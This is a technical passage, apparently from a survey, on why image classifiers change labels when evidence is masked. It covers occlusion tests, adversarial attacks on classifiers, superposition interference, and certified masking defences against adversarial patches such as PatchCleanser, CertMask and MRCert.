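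### Tests that separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results when an experimenter hides something else, changes the filler or retrains the network.

| Test | Other evidence takes over | The mask acts as evidence | Weaker features were learned badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the new class match something visible in the original input? | Usually | No, it tends to match the mask | Often not, and a common class may win by default |
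| Does hiding the rival evidence as well bring back the old label? | Yes | No | No, there may be no strong rival evidence to hide |
| Do random regions of the same size flip the label as often? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the filler's colour matter? | Little | Often a lot | Little |
| Does retraining restore the label? | Not reliably | Yes, once the network learns to ignore the filler | Yes, if training hides the strong feature |

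These are predictions for the simple cases. A flip can have several causes, and each test has ways of going wrong.

One check is to look for the new class in the picture, such as a tennis ball in a photograph relabelled "tennis ball". But people are poor judges of what a network uses, as the traffic light recognised from the sky shows. A better check is to show the network only the supposed rival evidence, as in the experiments with class-specific masks, and see whether it gives the new label. A label can also seem to fit the picture when the mask caused it. "Black grouse" is a sensible label for a half-hidden prairie grouse, but the black came from the mask.

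One test is to hide the rival evidence too. In the invented photograph of a Pomeranian, where the ball is strong evidence for the rival label, hiding the face gave a margin of −2. Hiding the ball as well leaves only the fur, so the margin rises to 1 and the classifier predicts "dog" again, with a probability of 73%.

In the version where the ball is weak evidence and the filler looks like a ball, covering the ball with a second patch of the same filler removes 0.5 of evidence for "ball" but adds another 1. The margin falls from −0.5 to −1, and the label stays "ball". The experimenter should also cover an irrelevant area of the same size, to check that the original label doesn't return just because more of the picture is covered. A change to a third class does not count as undoing the flip.

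**Hiding random regions.** Agarwal and Nguyen moved a grey square, 53 pixels wide, across 1,000 photographs. When the square was outside the box around the object, it changed the probability of the object's class by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when they inpainted the same area. In another example, a classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowered this to 0.391, but greying out regions of the background while leaving the car in view lowered it to 0.003.

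The random regions must match the original mask in both shape and area, because scattered squares can cause flips that one connected patch would not.

One way to tell is to change the filler. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 photographs and collected the labels of the 100,000 partly hidden pictures that LIME generated. With grey filler, about 20.5% of the labels came from just three of the 1,000 classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. An even spread would have given those three 0.3%. With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly.

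A label that stays the same whether the filler is black, grey or white may still depend on the mask's outline. Changing the outline while hiding the same feature tests for this. When inpainting works, it avoids the effects of both filler colour and outline, but it can also paint the hidden feature back in.

Training a network on masked pictures usually teaches it both to ignore the filler and to make better use of weak features. An experimenter could separate these effects by training two networks. The first would see filler only over parts of the picture that don't matter, so it would learn to ignore the filler without extra practice on the weak features. The second would see pictures with the strong feature removed but no filler added, for example by inpainting the feature. If only the first network keeps the label when the original mask covers the strong feature, the filler is the more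 likely cause of the flip, and if only the second does, the more likely cause is undertrained weak features.

Hooker and colleagues stress that even in this design, the retrained network is not the one whose decision the experimenter set out to explain. Retraining can show that the remaining features are sufficient for the right answer, but a flip in the original network depends on that network's weights.

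### When the remaining weights no longer fit

An artificial dataset used by Hooker and colleagues produces errors that none of the three explanations fits neatly. Each example has 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends only on whether z is positive. The vector a is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features contain information about the label. The vector d spreads a shared random disturbance η over all 16 features, and ε adds a little independent noise.

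Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model to data with twelve uninformative features and four informative ones, and removed the uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, but when they did, it fell only once they started removing the informative features.

The formula suggests why. The disturbance η is much larger than the signal in most features, so a good linear model must cancel it. The model can use the twelve uninformative features to do this, since they contain η but not z. Without them, the weights on the other four features no longer cancel η, which can then push the margin below zero.

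This flip is closest to the third explanation, since retraining fixes it. The filler did not cause it, because the filler equals each feature's average, which is about zero here, and the remaining disturbance is not real evidence for another class. However, the four informative features were not undertrained in the usual sense, because their weights were adequate as long as the other twelve features were present. A successful retraining therefore does not always identify a feature that the original network failed to learn.

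### A fall in one score or a rise in another

Different changes in the logits can produce the same flip. Suppose a network with only two classes gives "dog" a logit of 6 and "ball" a logit of 3. The table shows three possible results of hiding the dog's face.

| Dog logit | Ball logit | Margin | Probability of "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 88% |
| 6 | 8 | −2 | 88% |
| 3.5 | 5.5 | −2 | 88% |

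In the first row, the "dog" logit fell and the "ball" logit did not rise. If the "ball" logit of 3 comes from a ball in the picture, this fits the view that other evidence takes over. If the 3 is a default, it fits the view that the weaker features were learned badly. In the second row, the "dog" logit did not change, so hiding the face cannot have caused the flip by removing evidence for "dog". Something raised the "ball" logit, and the filler is a likely cause. The third row shows both effects.

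An experimenter who records only accuracy or the probability of the old class cannot tell these cases apart. The bird and remove-and-retrain results have this limitation because both are accuracy figures. When the logits are available, the experimenter can fix this by recording both logits before and after suppression and repeating the measurement with several fillers.

The new class's logit can rise for reasons other than the filler. The hidden feature may have counted against the new class, as the masts apparently counted against "ocean liner". In a network that isn't additive, hiding one object can also strengthen the evidence for another. If the rise appears with only one filler, or if the same filler also raises "ball" in unrelated pictures, the filler is the better explanation.

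Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a mask could lower both scores in the first row by 4, including the ball's, without affecting the prediction. With many classes, subtracting the average logit from each one removes such a shift and largely preserves a fall in a single class, since a fall of 5 in one class out of 1,000 moves the average by only 0.005.

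### Following a cue through the layers

Two preprints from 2026 examine a network's internal activity as well as its output. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ask how deep in a classifier an experimenter can still undo a visual cue's effect by changing the network's activity at the cue's original location. The cues are backgrounds and extra objects that correlate with the label in the training data. The datasets are Waterbirds, which shows birds on land or water backgrounds, and UrbanCars.

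They run the network on an original picture and on a copy without the cue. At one layer, they take the activity at the cue's location from the second run and insert it into the first, then let the network finish. The measure they call withdrawability is

W = (z − z′)/(z − z₀)

where z is the originally predicted class's logit on the original picture, z′ is its logit after the replacement and z₀ is its logit on the copy without the cue. If removing the cue from the picture lowers the logit from 6 to 2, and the internal replacement lowers it to 3, W is 0.75. They also measure how much of the difference between the two runs remains at the cue's location.

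In 79.6% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the network and dataset, the difference spread beyond that location before W collapsed. In 86.2% to 93.1% of cases, W eventually stayed at or below 0.20 for at least three layers in a row, which Wang and Lu call evidence lock-in. Lock-in began at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, changing the activity where the cue had been no longer undid most of its effect.

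Some of this follows from how the networks are built. Wang and Lu never replace the extra token that determines ViT-B/16's label. After the last layer, replacing image patches cannot affect that token, so W has to reach zero there. The experiment adds the depth at which control is lost, though Wang and Lu report that replacing a wider area can delay lock-in.

In the paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, "removed" refers to a change made inside the network. In the run that the researchers alter, the input contains the cue, and they remove its local traces only later, within the network. Masking the cue in the input prevents it from ever entering the layers. The study uses the copy without the cue as its reference point, so it cannot show that a cue's influence survives input masking.

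We also learn little from it about label flips. Wang and Lu kept a case if removing the cue lowered the original class's logit by at least 0.5, whether or not the label changed, and W does not track the rival class's logit. In Waterbirds, they "removed" a land background by replacing it with a water background, or the reverse, which takes away evidence for one class and adds evidence for the other.

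One result does concern competition between cues in a network with fixed weights. Wang and Lu trained a method that corrects for a cue inside the network. In 11.8% of the UrbanCars cases, correcting for one cue raised the measured influence of the other by more than 0.05 on their scale. But because the scale compares probabilities, the second cue's measured influence can rise even if its effect on the logits is unchanged, since the first cue no longer keeps the probability close to 100%.

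### Steering between rival features

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studies competition inside Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Harshavardhan extracts the model's features with sparse autoencoders, as in the aircraft experiment, and calls two features rivals if one tends to be weak when the other is strong across a set of short-answer factual questions from the PopQA collection.

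To test whether rivals affect the answer, Harshavardhan picked 20 pairs of rival features and 50 questions on which the model's answers varied widely. For each pair, he added a vector to the model's activity at layer 10 to push it towards one feature and away from the other. At the lowest strength, this changed an average of 10 of the 50 answers, compared with 7 for a random direction of the same length. The rival direction changed more answers than the random one for 15 of the 20 pairs. Its advantage weakened at the highest strength, where any large push disrupts the model.

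A "flip" here means any change in the output, so the figures do not measure how often the model switched to the answer that the strengthened feature supports. We would expect that switch if two pieces of evidence were competing. The model was also pushed towards one feature and away from the other at the same time, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

The random direction is also a weak control. Directions for real features may affect the output more than random ones even if the features aren't rivals, so a better comparison would use pairs of unrelated features. A negative correlation across questions doesn't necessarily mean that one feature suppresses another. Features for film directors and capital cities would be negatively correlated just because few questions concern both.

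Harshavardhan tested one model on one dataset and removed nothing from the questions, so the 20% does not estimate how often hiding evidence changes an answer. Testing this would require deleting the words that support the model's first answer, then checking whether the rival feature grows stronger and whether the model switches to the answer that feature supports.

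## Attacks that weaken the true class

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration may weaken the evidence for the true class or strengthen the evidence for another class. Like Harshavardhan's steering experiment, it can also do both, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Attacks that only weaken the true class best support the view that other evidence takes over, because the new label then depends on what was already in the input.

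### Why an attacker need not choose the new label

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a class that the attacker chose in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. If y is the true class and an attack changes each logit S by some amount ΔS, the label flips as soon as any rival c satisfies

S_c + ΔS_c > S_y + ΔS_y

An attacker who only lowers the true class's score, S_y, doesn't have to pick the rival class c, because the highest-scoring rival is the first to exceed S_y. The table shows this with invented logits for a photograph of a dog.

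| Attack | Dog | Ball | Cat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 1 | dog |
| Weakens "dog" | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | ball |
| Weakens "dog", strengthens "ball" | 4 | 4.5 | 1 | ball |
| Strengthens "cat" | 6 | 3 | 6.5 | cat |
| Weakens "dog" further | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | ball |

In the last row, an attacker who wants the label "cat" fails however far "dog" falls, because "ball" still ranks above "cat". A targeted attack also has to change how the target compares with the other classes, unless the target is already the runner-up.

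Many untargeted attacks try to raise the training loss, −ln P(y), where y is the true class. This loss rises at the rate 1 − P(y) as the true class's logit falls, and at the rate P(c) as the logit of a rival class c rises. At the original logits above, P("ball") is 88% of 1 − P("dog"), so raising the "ball" logit increases the loss 88% as fast as lowering the "dog" logit. An untargeted attack can therefore strengthen the leading rival even though its objective is written only in terms of the true class's probability.

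This complicates a result in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, 2021). Among adversarial examples that fooled a different network from the one used to make them, 71% received a label that was already among the top five predictions for the unaltered picture. A wrong label picked at random from 1,000 classes would be in the top five less than 1% of the time. The new label is usually one that already ranked highly, as the takeover view predicts, but the attack may also have raised its score.

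Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, describe an attack on source-code classifiers whose search aims only to lower the true label's probability. One of their tasks is finding vulnerabilities, which has only two labels, so lowering one label's probability raises the other's. Some of their changes insert lines that do nothing, leaving the original code intact. If such a change flips the label, the added text caused the flip, even though the objective was only to weaken the true label.

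### Suppression and promotion in the same picture

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the two effects separately. They divided adversarial pictures into small squares and undid the attacker's changes in one square at a time. For each square, they recorded how far the true class's logit recovered (d₀) and how far the target's logit fell (d_t), and computed

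r = log₂(d_t/d₀)

If r is above 1, the changes in that square mainly promote the target. If r is below −1, they mainly suppress the true class. Between −1 and 1, they do both to a similar extent. For example, if undoing a square's changes raises the true class's score by 0.5 and lowers the target's by 2, r is 2.

In a picture of a Japanese spaniel altered to be labelled "bullfrog", the changes over the dog's face mainly suppressed "Japanese spaniel", while others promoted "bullfrog". In a picture of a badger altered to be labelled "computer", the changes in most of the squares promoted "computer". Xu and colleagues analysed 5,000 adversarial examples from four attacks on two networks, but do not report how common each kind of change was overall.

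One of their pictures contained both a hamster and a cup, like the photograph of a dog with a ball. The attacks that turned "hamster" into "cup" suppressed the hamster's region and also promoted the cup's region, even though the cup was already in plain view.

Xu and colleagues also tested an attack that could alter only the region with the strongest evidence for the true class. For a picture of a flatworm altered to get the label "knot", this restriction raised the largest distortion in any square from 0.25 to 1.2. They conclude that weakening the true class alone is inefficient, because the original attack had also strengthened the evidence for "knot" elsewhere in the picture.

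This test needed a control region of the same size, because a smaller area might require larger changes wherever it lies. Another of their results suggests that area is not the whole explanation. One attack on a ResNet originally altered about 268,000 pixel values per picture. When they restricted it to the squares with the largest effects, it altered about 21,000 and still succeeded every time, with almost the same total distortion.

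Some units in a ResNet-152 respond to recognisable concepts. When an attack changed the label from "table lamp" to "studio couch", the lamp units in a late layer responded less and the sofa units responded more. When another attack changed "airliner" to "seashore", a unit for the colour blue responded to both the original and the altered picture, because both sky and sea can be blue. The original picture therefore already contained some evidence for the new label.

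All the attacks in the pixel and region tests were targeted, so they had to make one particular class score highest. The results are less informative about untargeted attacks, which can succeed with whichever wrong class scores closest to the true class.

### Disrupting features that many networks share

The feature importance-aware attack comes closer to suppressing the true class alone. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, designed it to transfer, meaning that examples made on one network should also fool others. They reasoned that each network picks up some of its own incidental patterns, but all networks rely on features of the object, so an attack that disrupts these shared features should transfer better.

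To find those features, they look at a middle layer of one network and calculate how each feature there affects the true class's logit. They average this influence over many copies of the picture with random pixels missing. Features of the object tend to keep their influence from copy to copy, while incidental patterns tend to average out. If fᵢ is a feature's activity and Δᵢ its average influence, the attack lowers

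L = Σ Δᵢfᵢ

The attack weakens the true class by reducing features that support it and increasing features that count against it. The formula doesn't include any rival class.

The table shows how often examples made on VGG-16 fooled three other networks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM, which raises the loss at the output | 80.3% | 74.6% | 84.4% |
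| NRDM, which distorts all features alike | 73.6% | 57.1% | 73.0% |
| Feature importance-aware attack | 95.7% | 92.3% | 95.3% |

The attack worked best when the examples were made on VGG-16. Examples made on Inception-v3 fooled other ordinary networks 64.9% to 83.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that the attack improved on earlier ones by an average of 9.5% against ordinary networks and 12.8% against networks trained to resist adversarial examples. It also did much better than versions that used unaveraged influences or ignored influence.

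The comparison with NRDM is the most relevant here because both attacks damage a network's internal features. Damaging the features that support the true class flips labels more reliably than damaging features indiscriminately. In one illustration, the networks' attention also moved from the object to unimportant parts of the picture, as it might if other evidence now determined the label.

Increasing a feature that counts against the true class often also adds evidence for another class. In Zintgraf and colleagues' photograph, for example, strengthening the parts of the face that counted against "tabby cat" might also add evidence for another kind of cat. Wang and colleagues report how often the label was wrong, but not which label the classifier chose instead or whether that label's logit had risen.

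### Added evidence that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that attacks can work by changing features that are informative but fragile. Suppose each input x has a true class y, which is either +1 or −1. A feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst small change allowed to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. With two classes, reversing such a feature both weakens the true class and strengthens the other.

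Researchers tested whether adversarial changes contain real evidence for the new class. They altered training pictures until a standard network gave each one a chosen wrong label, relabelled the pictures with those labels, and trained new networks on them. They then tested the new networks on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
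|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, one fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, for example, every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would label real dogs as cats. The trained network still recognised many ordinary pictures correctly, so the attacker's changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class.

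This is strong evidence that attacks can add signal, but not that all do. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran built adversarial examples that could not teach a network the new class. They also cite Goh's finding that visible features can explain a small part of the accuracy when the wrong labels are random.

Non-robust features also occur in unaltered pictures, so they could determine the new label after an experimenter hides a dog's face. Such a flip would fit the takeover view even if nobody could see evidence for the new class in the picture.

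In *Feature-Filter*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that attacks strengthen "recessive" features, which only networks use, and hardly affect "dominant" ones, which people can understand. They therefore filtered out fine detail, where they expected most of the recessive features to be. A mild filter changed the label of 98.2% of 500 adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures but only 3% of unaltered ones. People could still identify 96.53% of a set of ImageNet pictures after much heavier filtering.

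These results show that the wrong labels depended on fragile changes, but not what those changes did. A fine pattern that suppressed the true class would also stop working once the filter removed it. Liu and colleagues tested only one attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. It tends to leave a picture barely on the wrong side of the boundary, where many disturbances could change the label again. In their comparison, a 10-degree rotation changed the label of 93.33% of the adversarial pictures.

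Universal perturbations provide more direct evidence of added signal. Each is a single faint pattern that fools a network when added to many different pictures. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a network's logits for the altered pictures correlated strongly with its logits for the pattern alone and only weakly with those for the original pictures. The pattern therefore worked much like a filler that resembles a class.

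Changes designed for one picture behave differently. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) found that, when these changes are shown alone, the network responds to them as it does to noise. They corrupt the picture's own features more than random noise does, and they form new features only in combination with the picture, so the combined effect is not the sum of separate contributions from the picture and the attack.

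### Interference between features

Superposition could explain how one change can suppress the true class and promote another. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Activating one feature then partly activates or suppresses others, which is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) pointed out that an attacker could exploit this interference, and found that the vulnerability of small networks closely tracked the number of features per dimension, increasing as it increased.

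Suppose a network represents classes A, B and C in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). It adds up the evidence along these directions and computes each class's logit by projecting the total onto that class's direction. The correct label is the class with the most evidence in the input.

| | A | B | C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | A |
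| Logits before | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | A |
| Evidence after | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |
| Logits after | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.24 | B |

The attacker adds a little evidence for C without changing the evidence for A or B. Because C's direction points partly away from A and partly towards B, the addition lowers A's logit and raises B's. The label flips to B, although the input still contains more evidence for A than for B.

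Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied networks of this kind. If w_A and w_B are the directions of the true and new classes, they prove that the most efficient attack changes the input for any class i in proportion to

wᵢ · (w_B − w_A)

In the example this gives −1 for A, 1 for B and 1.4 for C, so the attack changes the evidence for C most. The cosine similarity between this prediction and attacks found by a standard search averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the network had a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

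The geometry also affected how often attacks transferred between networks. When the training data did not determine how the directions were arranged, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing some of the features in the data raised this to 33%, and correlations across all the classes raised it to 98%.

Independent researchers repeated the toy experiments in 2026 and found the same broad patterns. As a control, they also measured random changes that happened to flip the label. These had a similarity of 0.64 to the predicted attack in the smallest network but only 0.21 in the largest, so part of the agreement in small networks comes from looking only at successful attacks.

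The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and measured how attacks affected classes other than the true and new ones. An attack that changed "truck" to "car" also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship". These side effects correlated at 0.89 with the predicted interference when the last layer had two dimensions, but at only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was also less accurate (58.7% compared with 89.3%). Strong regularisation produced a correlation of 0.79 even without a narrow layer.

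*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found about twice as much interference in vulnerable toy networks as in robust ones. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

### How far attacks support the takeover view

Attacks support the claim that a rival is often close behind the true class. Most of the transferable examples in Ozbulak's study were reclassified into a class that the network had already ranked highly, and Wang and colleagues flipped labels reliably without targeting a particular rival. Neither study shows that the rival won without being strengthened itself. Where researchers measured both classes, as with the hamster and the cup, the attacks usually strengthened the new class as well as weakening the old one.

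A better test would be to record both logits before and after an untargeted attack, as with a masked picture. If the winning class's logit had not risen, that would support the takeover view. Even this test is imperfect because of interference, in which weakening one feature raises another class's logit because their directions overlap.

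## The case for masking defences

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image where an attacker controls every pixel. It can be a printed sticker on a real object. The patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, so it can concentrate a lot of evidence for a wrong class in a small area.

Hiding the strongest evidence in an ordinary photograph can make a classifier lose the correct label. In a picture with such a patch, the strongest evidence is the patch itself, so hiding it can restore the correct label. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 6 for "dog" and 3 for "ball". A patch in the corner adds 7 to "ball", which then wins by 10 to 6. Masking the patch restores the original logits, and the label flips back to "dog" because the remaining evidence comes from the true content of the picture.

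The defender does not know where the patch is, however, and a mask in the wrong place may hide the dog's face instead. Masking defences therefore need pictures with enough redundancy that a misplaced mask does not change the label. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) explicitly assumes that predictions on images without adversarial pixels are "generally correct and invariant to the masking operation", and gives the example of a dog that people can still recognise under one or two masks. Developers can test whether the assumption holds for a particular picture, and the defence's guarantee covers only the pictures that pass.

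### How PatchCleanser works

PatchCleanser works with any image classifier. Most earlier defences with a guarantee needed networks such as BagNets, in which a patch could corrupt only a few local scores. The best of them classified about 55% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, while ordinary networks reached 80% to 90%.

The attacker may place one square patch anywhere, fill it with anything, and know every detail of the classifier and the defence. The defender needs to know only an upper limit on the patch's size.

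The defence starts with a set of masks chosen so that every possible patch lies entirely under at least one of them. Trying every position would take too long, since a 24-pixel square fits into a 224-pixel picture in about 40,000 places. Larger masks can be spaced further apart. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask needs a width of

m = p + s − 1

If a patch starts too far along to fit under one mask, it fits under the next. For a 32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of the picture, using six mask positions along each side gives a step of s = 33 pixels between masks and a mask width of m = 64 pixels. Each of the 36 masks hides about 8% of the picture.

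In the first round, the classifier labels 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask. If the labels differ, PatchCleanser takes each mask that disagreed with the majority and combines it with every mask in the set. There are three possible outcomes:

1. All the one-mask labels agree, and PatchCleanser outputs that label.
2. The labels disagree, but one of the disagreeing masks gives a label that no second mask changes. PatchCleanser outputs that label.
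3. Every disagreeing mask fails this test, and PatchCleanser outputs the majority label.

If the first mask hides the patch, the rest of the picture is clean, so a second mask should not affect the label. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will hide it, and the label should change.

### An example with four masks

In a made-up example, a strip of nine pixels shows a dog, and an attacker can place a patch two pixels wide anywhere on it. Four masks, each three pixels wide, cover every possible patch position: A hides pixels 1–3, B hides 3–5, C hides 5–7 and D hides 7–9. If the attacker puts the patch on pixels 5 and 6, only C hides all of it.

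| First mask | Label | With A | With B | With C | With D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fox | fox | fox | dog | fox | Discard |
| B | cat | – | – | – | – | Majority, no second round |
| C | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | Output "dog" |
| D | cat | – | – | – | – | Majority, no second round |

"Cat" is the majority label, so masks A and C, which gave other labels, go to a second round. Adding C to A hides the patch and changes "fox" to "dog", which rules out "fox". No second mask changes C's label, so PatchCleanser outputs "dog". A simple vote on the first round would have chosen "cat".

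### Why the guarantee holds

Xiang and colleagues say a classifier has two-mask correctness on a clean picture if it gives the true label under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. They prove that when this holds, PatchCleanser outputs the true label no matter which patch within the size limit the attacker adds.

Let M be a mask that covers the patch. With M in place, the patched picture is identical, pixel for pixel, to the clean picture under M. The classifier therefore gives the true label under M alone and under M with any second mask. Each of the three outcomes follows from this:

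- If all the one-mask labels agree, they agree with M's label, which is the true one.
- PatchCleanser outputs a disagreeing label only if no second mask changes it. M is one of the second masks and always gives the true label, so a wrong label cannot pass.
- If the majority label is wrong, M is among the disagreeing masks. No second mask changes its label, so PatchCleanser outputs the true label in the second round and never falls back on the majority.

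The proof holds whatever the patch looks like, so developers can certify a picture without simulating an attack. They run the classifier on the clean picture under every pair of masks and check that each label is right. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass.

The filler does not have to be neutral either, because the check uses the same masks as the defence. Missingness bias can reduce the number of pictures that pass, but the guarantee still holds for those that do. For a picture to pass, the margin m′, including the filler's term r, must stay above zero for every rival class and every pair of masks.

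Because the check requires the true label, certified accuracy on a test set only estimates how well the defence will work on new pictures. The check is also stricter than necessary, since a picture can fail it even when PatchCleanser would resist every patch on that picture.

### How many pictures pass

In the original experiments, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the picture was 62.1%. The best earlier defence in the comparison reached 54.6% accuracy on clean pictures and 26.0% certified accuracy.

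These figures also measure redundancy. For 62.1% of the pictures, no pair of masks in the set produced a wrong label, although a pair can hide up to 16% of the picture. For another 21.8%, PatchCleanser labelled the clean picture correctly, but at least one pair of masks produced a wrong label.

Certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects, which a mask is less likely to hide completely. It also varied between classes, from 100% for hamsters to 4% for the Appenzeller, a Swiss breed of dog. The Appenzeller may have scored low because it resembles several related breeds, so hiding a few markings could be enough to make the classifier predict another breed.

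Training makes a large difference. Xiang and colleagues normally trained their networks with Cutout, which hides two random squares in each training picture, but they also tested networks trained without it. The patches in the table cover 2% of the picture for ImageNet and 2.4% for the other two collections.

| Pictures | Network | Clean accuracy, without and with Cutout | Certified accuracy, without and with Cutout |
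|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 83.6%, 83.9% | 59.4%, 62.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 81.1%, 81.6% | 41.6%, 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 94.3%, 97.8% | 39.4%, 78.8% |
| House numbers | ResNet | 96.6%, 96.9% | 0.9%, 65.3% |

On house numbers, training with Cutout barely changed clean accuracy but raised certified accuracy from almost nothing to about two thirds. The pictures must have contained enough evidence to classify them correctly under two masks, but the ordinary network either had not learned to use it or treated the masks as evidence. Normally trained classifiers do just as badly on traffic signs, where *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena and Verma, 2026) reports certified accuracy of 1.7% to 4.8%.

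Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the stated limits. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using patches designed against the undefended network. Its accuracy was 77.2% under a weak version of the attack and 69.9% under a stronger one, both above its certified accuracy of 63.6% on the same pictures.

Certified accuracy falls when the attacker can use more patches or a larger one. Against two patches of 1% each, it was 45.8% on a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%. Against a patch half as wide and half as high as the picture, it was 20.5%. The defence is also slow. With 36 masks, it took about 0.67 seconds per picture, compared with 0.017 for the undefended transformer. With four masks, it took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

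### CertMask's single round

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work without the second round. It places the masks so that exactly k of them cover each possible patch, where k is usually 6. If the one-mask labels disagree and some class appears exactly k times, CertMask outputs that class. Otherwise it outputs the majority label.

Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask gives a vision transformer 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. They attribute the gain to hiding less of the image. CertMask applies one mask at a time, and its masks are 48 pixels wide instead of 64.

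CertMask's theorems prove only that the masks cover every patch often enough, not that the vote then gives the true label. Suppose there are 100 masks, and the six that cover the patch all give "dog". A seventh leaves a sliver of the patch visible, but the classifier still recognises the dog. The other 93 give "cat". No class has exactly six votes, so CertMask falls back on the majority and outputs "cat". An attacker who knows the rule could aim for this result. It could also happen by chance, because neighbouring masks overlap heavily.

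The 75.5% is therefore not the same kind of guarantee as PatchCleanser's 62.1%. A closer comparison may be Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that guarantees only that it will detect an attack. Xiang and colleagues measured its certified accuracy at up to 74.3% for the same type of network and patch size.

The gain in speed is also doubtful, because CertMask needs many more masks than PatchCleanser. Lyu and colleagues point out that CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. By their own formula, though, the setting behind the 75.5% takes 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser, with its 36 masks, needs at most 1,296 runs of the classifier, and only 36 when the first round is unanimous.

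### Certifying a picture that may already be patched

A system in use receives pictures without labels, and some may already contain a patch. PatchCleanser's check requires the true label, but one could try using the classifier's label for the unmasked picture instead. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows why this cannot certify a successfully attacked picture. If the clean original would have passed the check, the classifier gives the true label when a mask covers the patch. The attack has made the label for the unmasked picture wrong, so the two labels differ and the picture fails the check. PatchCleanser may still output the right label, but the user has no certificate for it.

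MRCert avoids this problem by checking whether one further patch could change its output. The original picture differs from the patched one only inside the patch, so a further patch in the same place could restore the original. If no further patch can change the output, the output must be the same as for the original.

This means allowing for two patches, the attacker's and the hypothetical one, which MRCert does by combining up to four masks. It first checks whether any pair of masks changes the unmasked label. If none does, it outputs that label, and certifies it if no combination of three masks changes it either. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and outputs that label. It certifies the label if, for such a mask, the label also stays the same when any three further masks are added. If it finds no such mask, it outputs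 its best guess without a certificate.

The table compares MRCert with PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, on ImageNet. The last column covers only patched pictures that fooled the undefended network, and gives the share for which the defence found and certified the right label.

| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, clean pictures | Certified, successful attacks |
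|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | 0% |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 35.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | 0% |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 24.8% |

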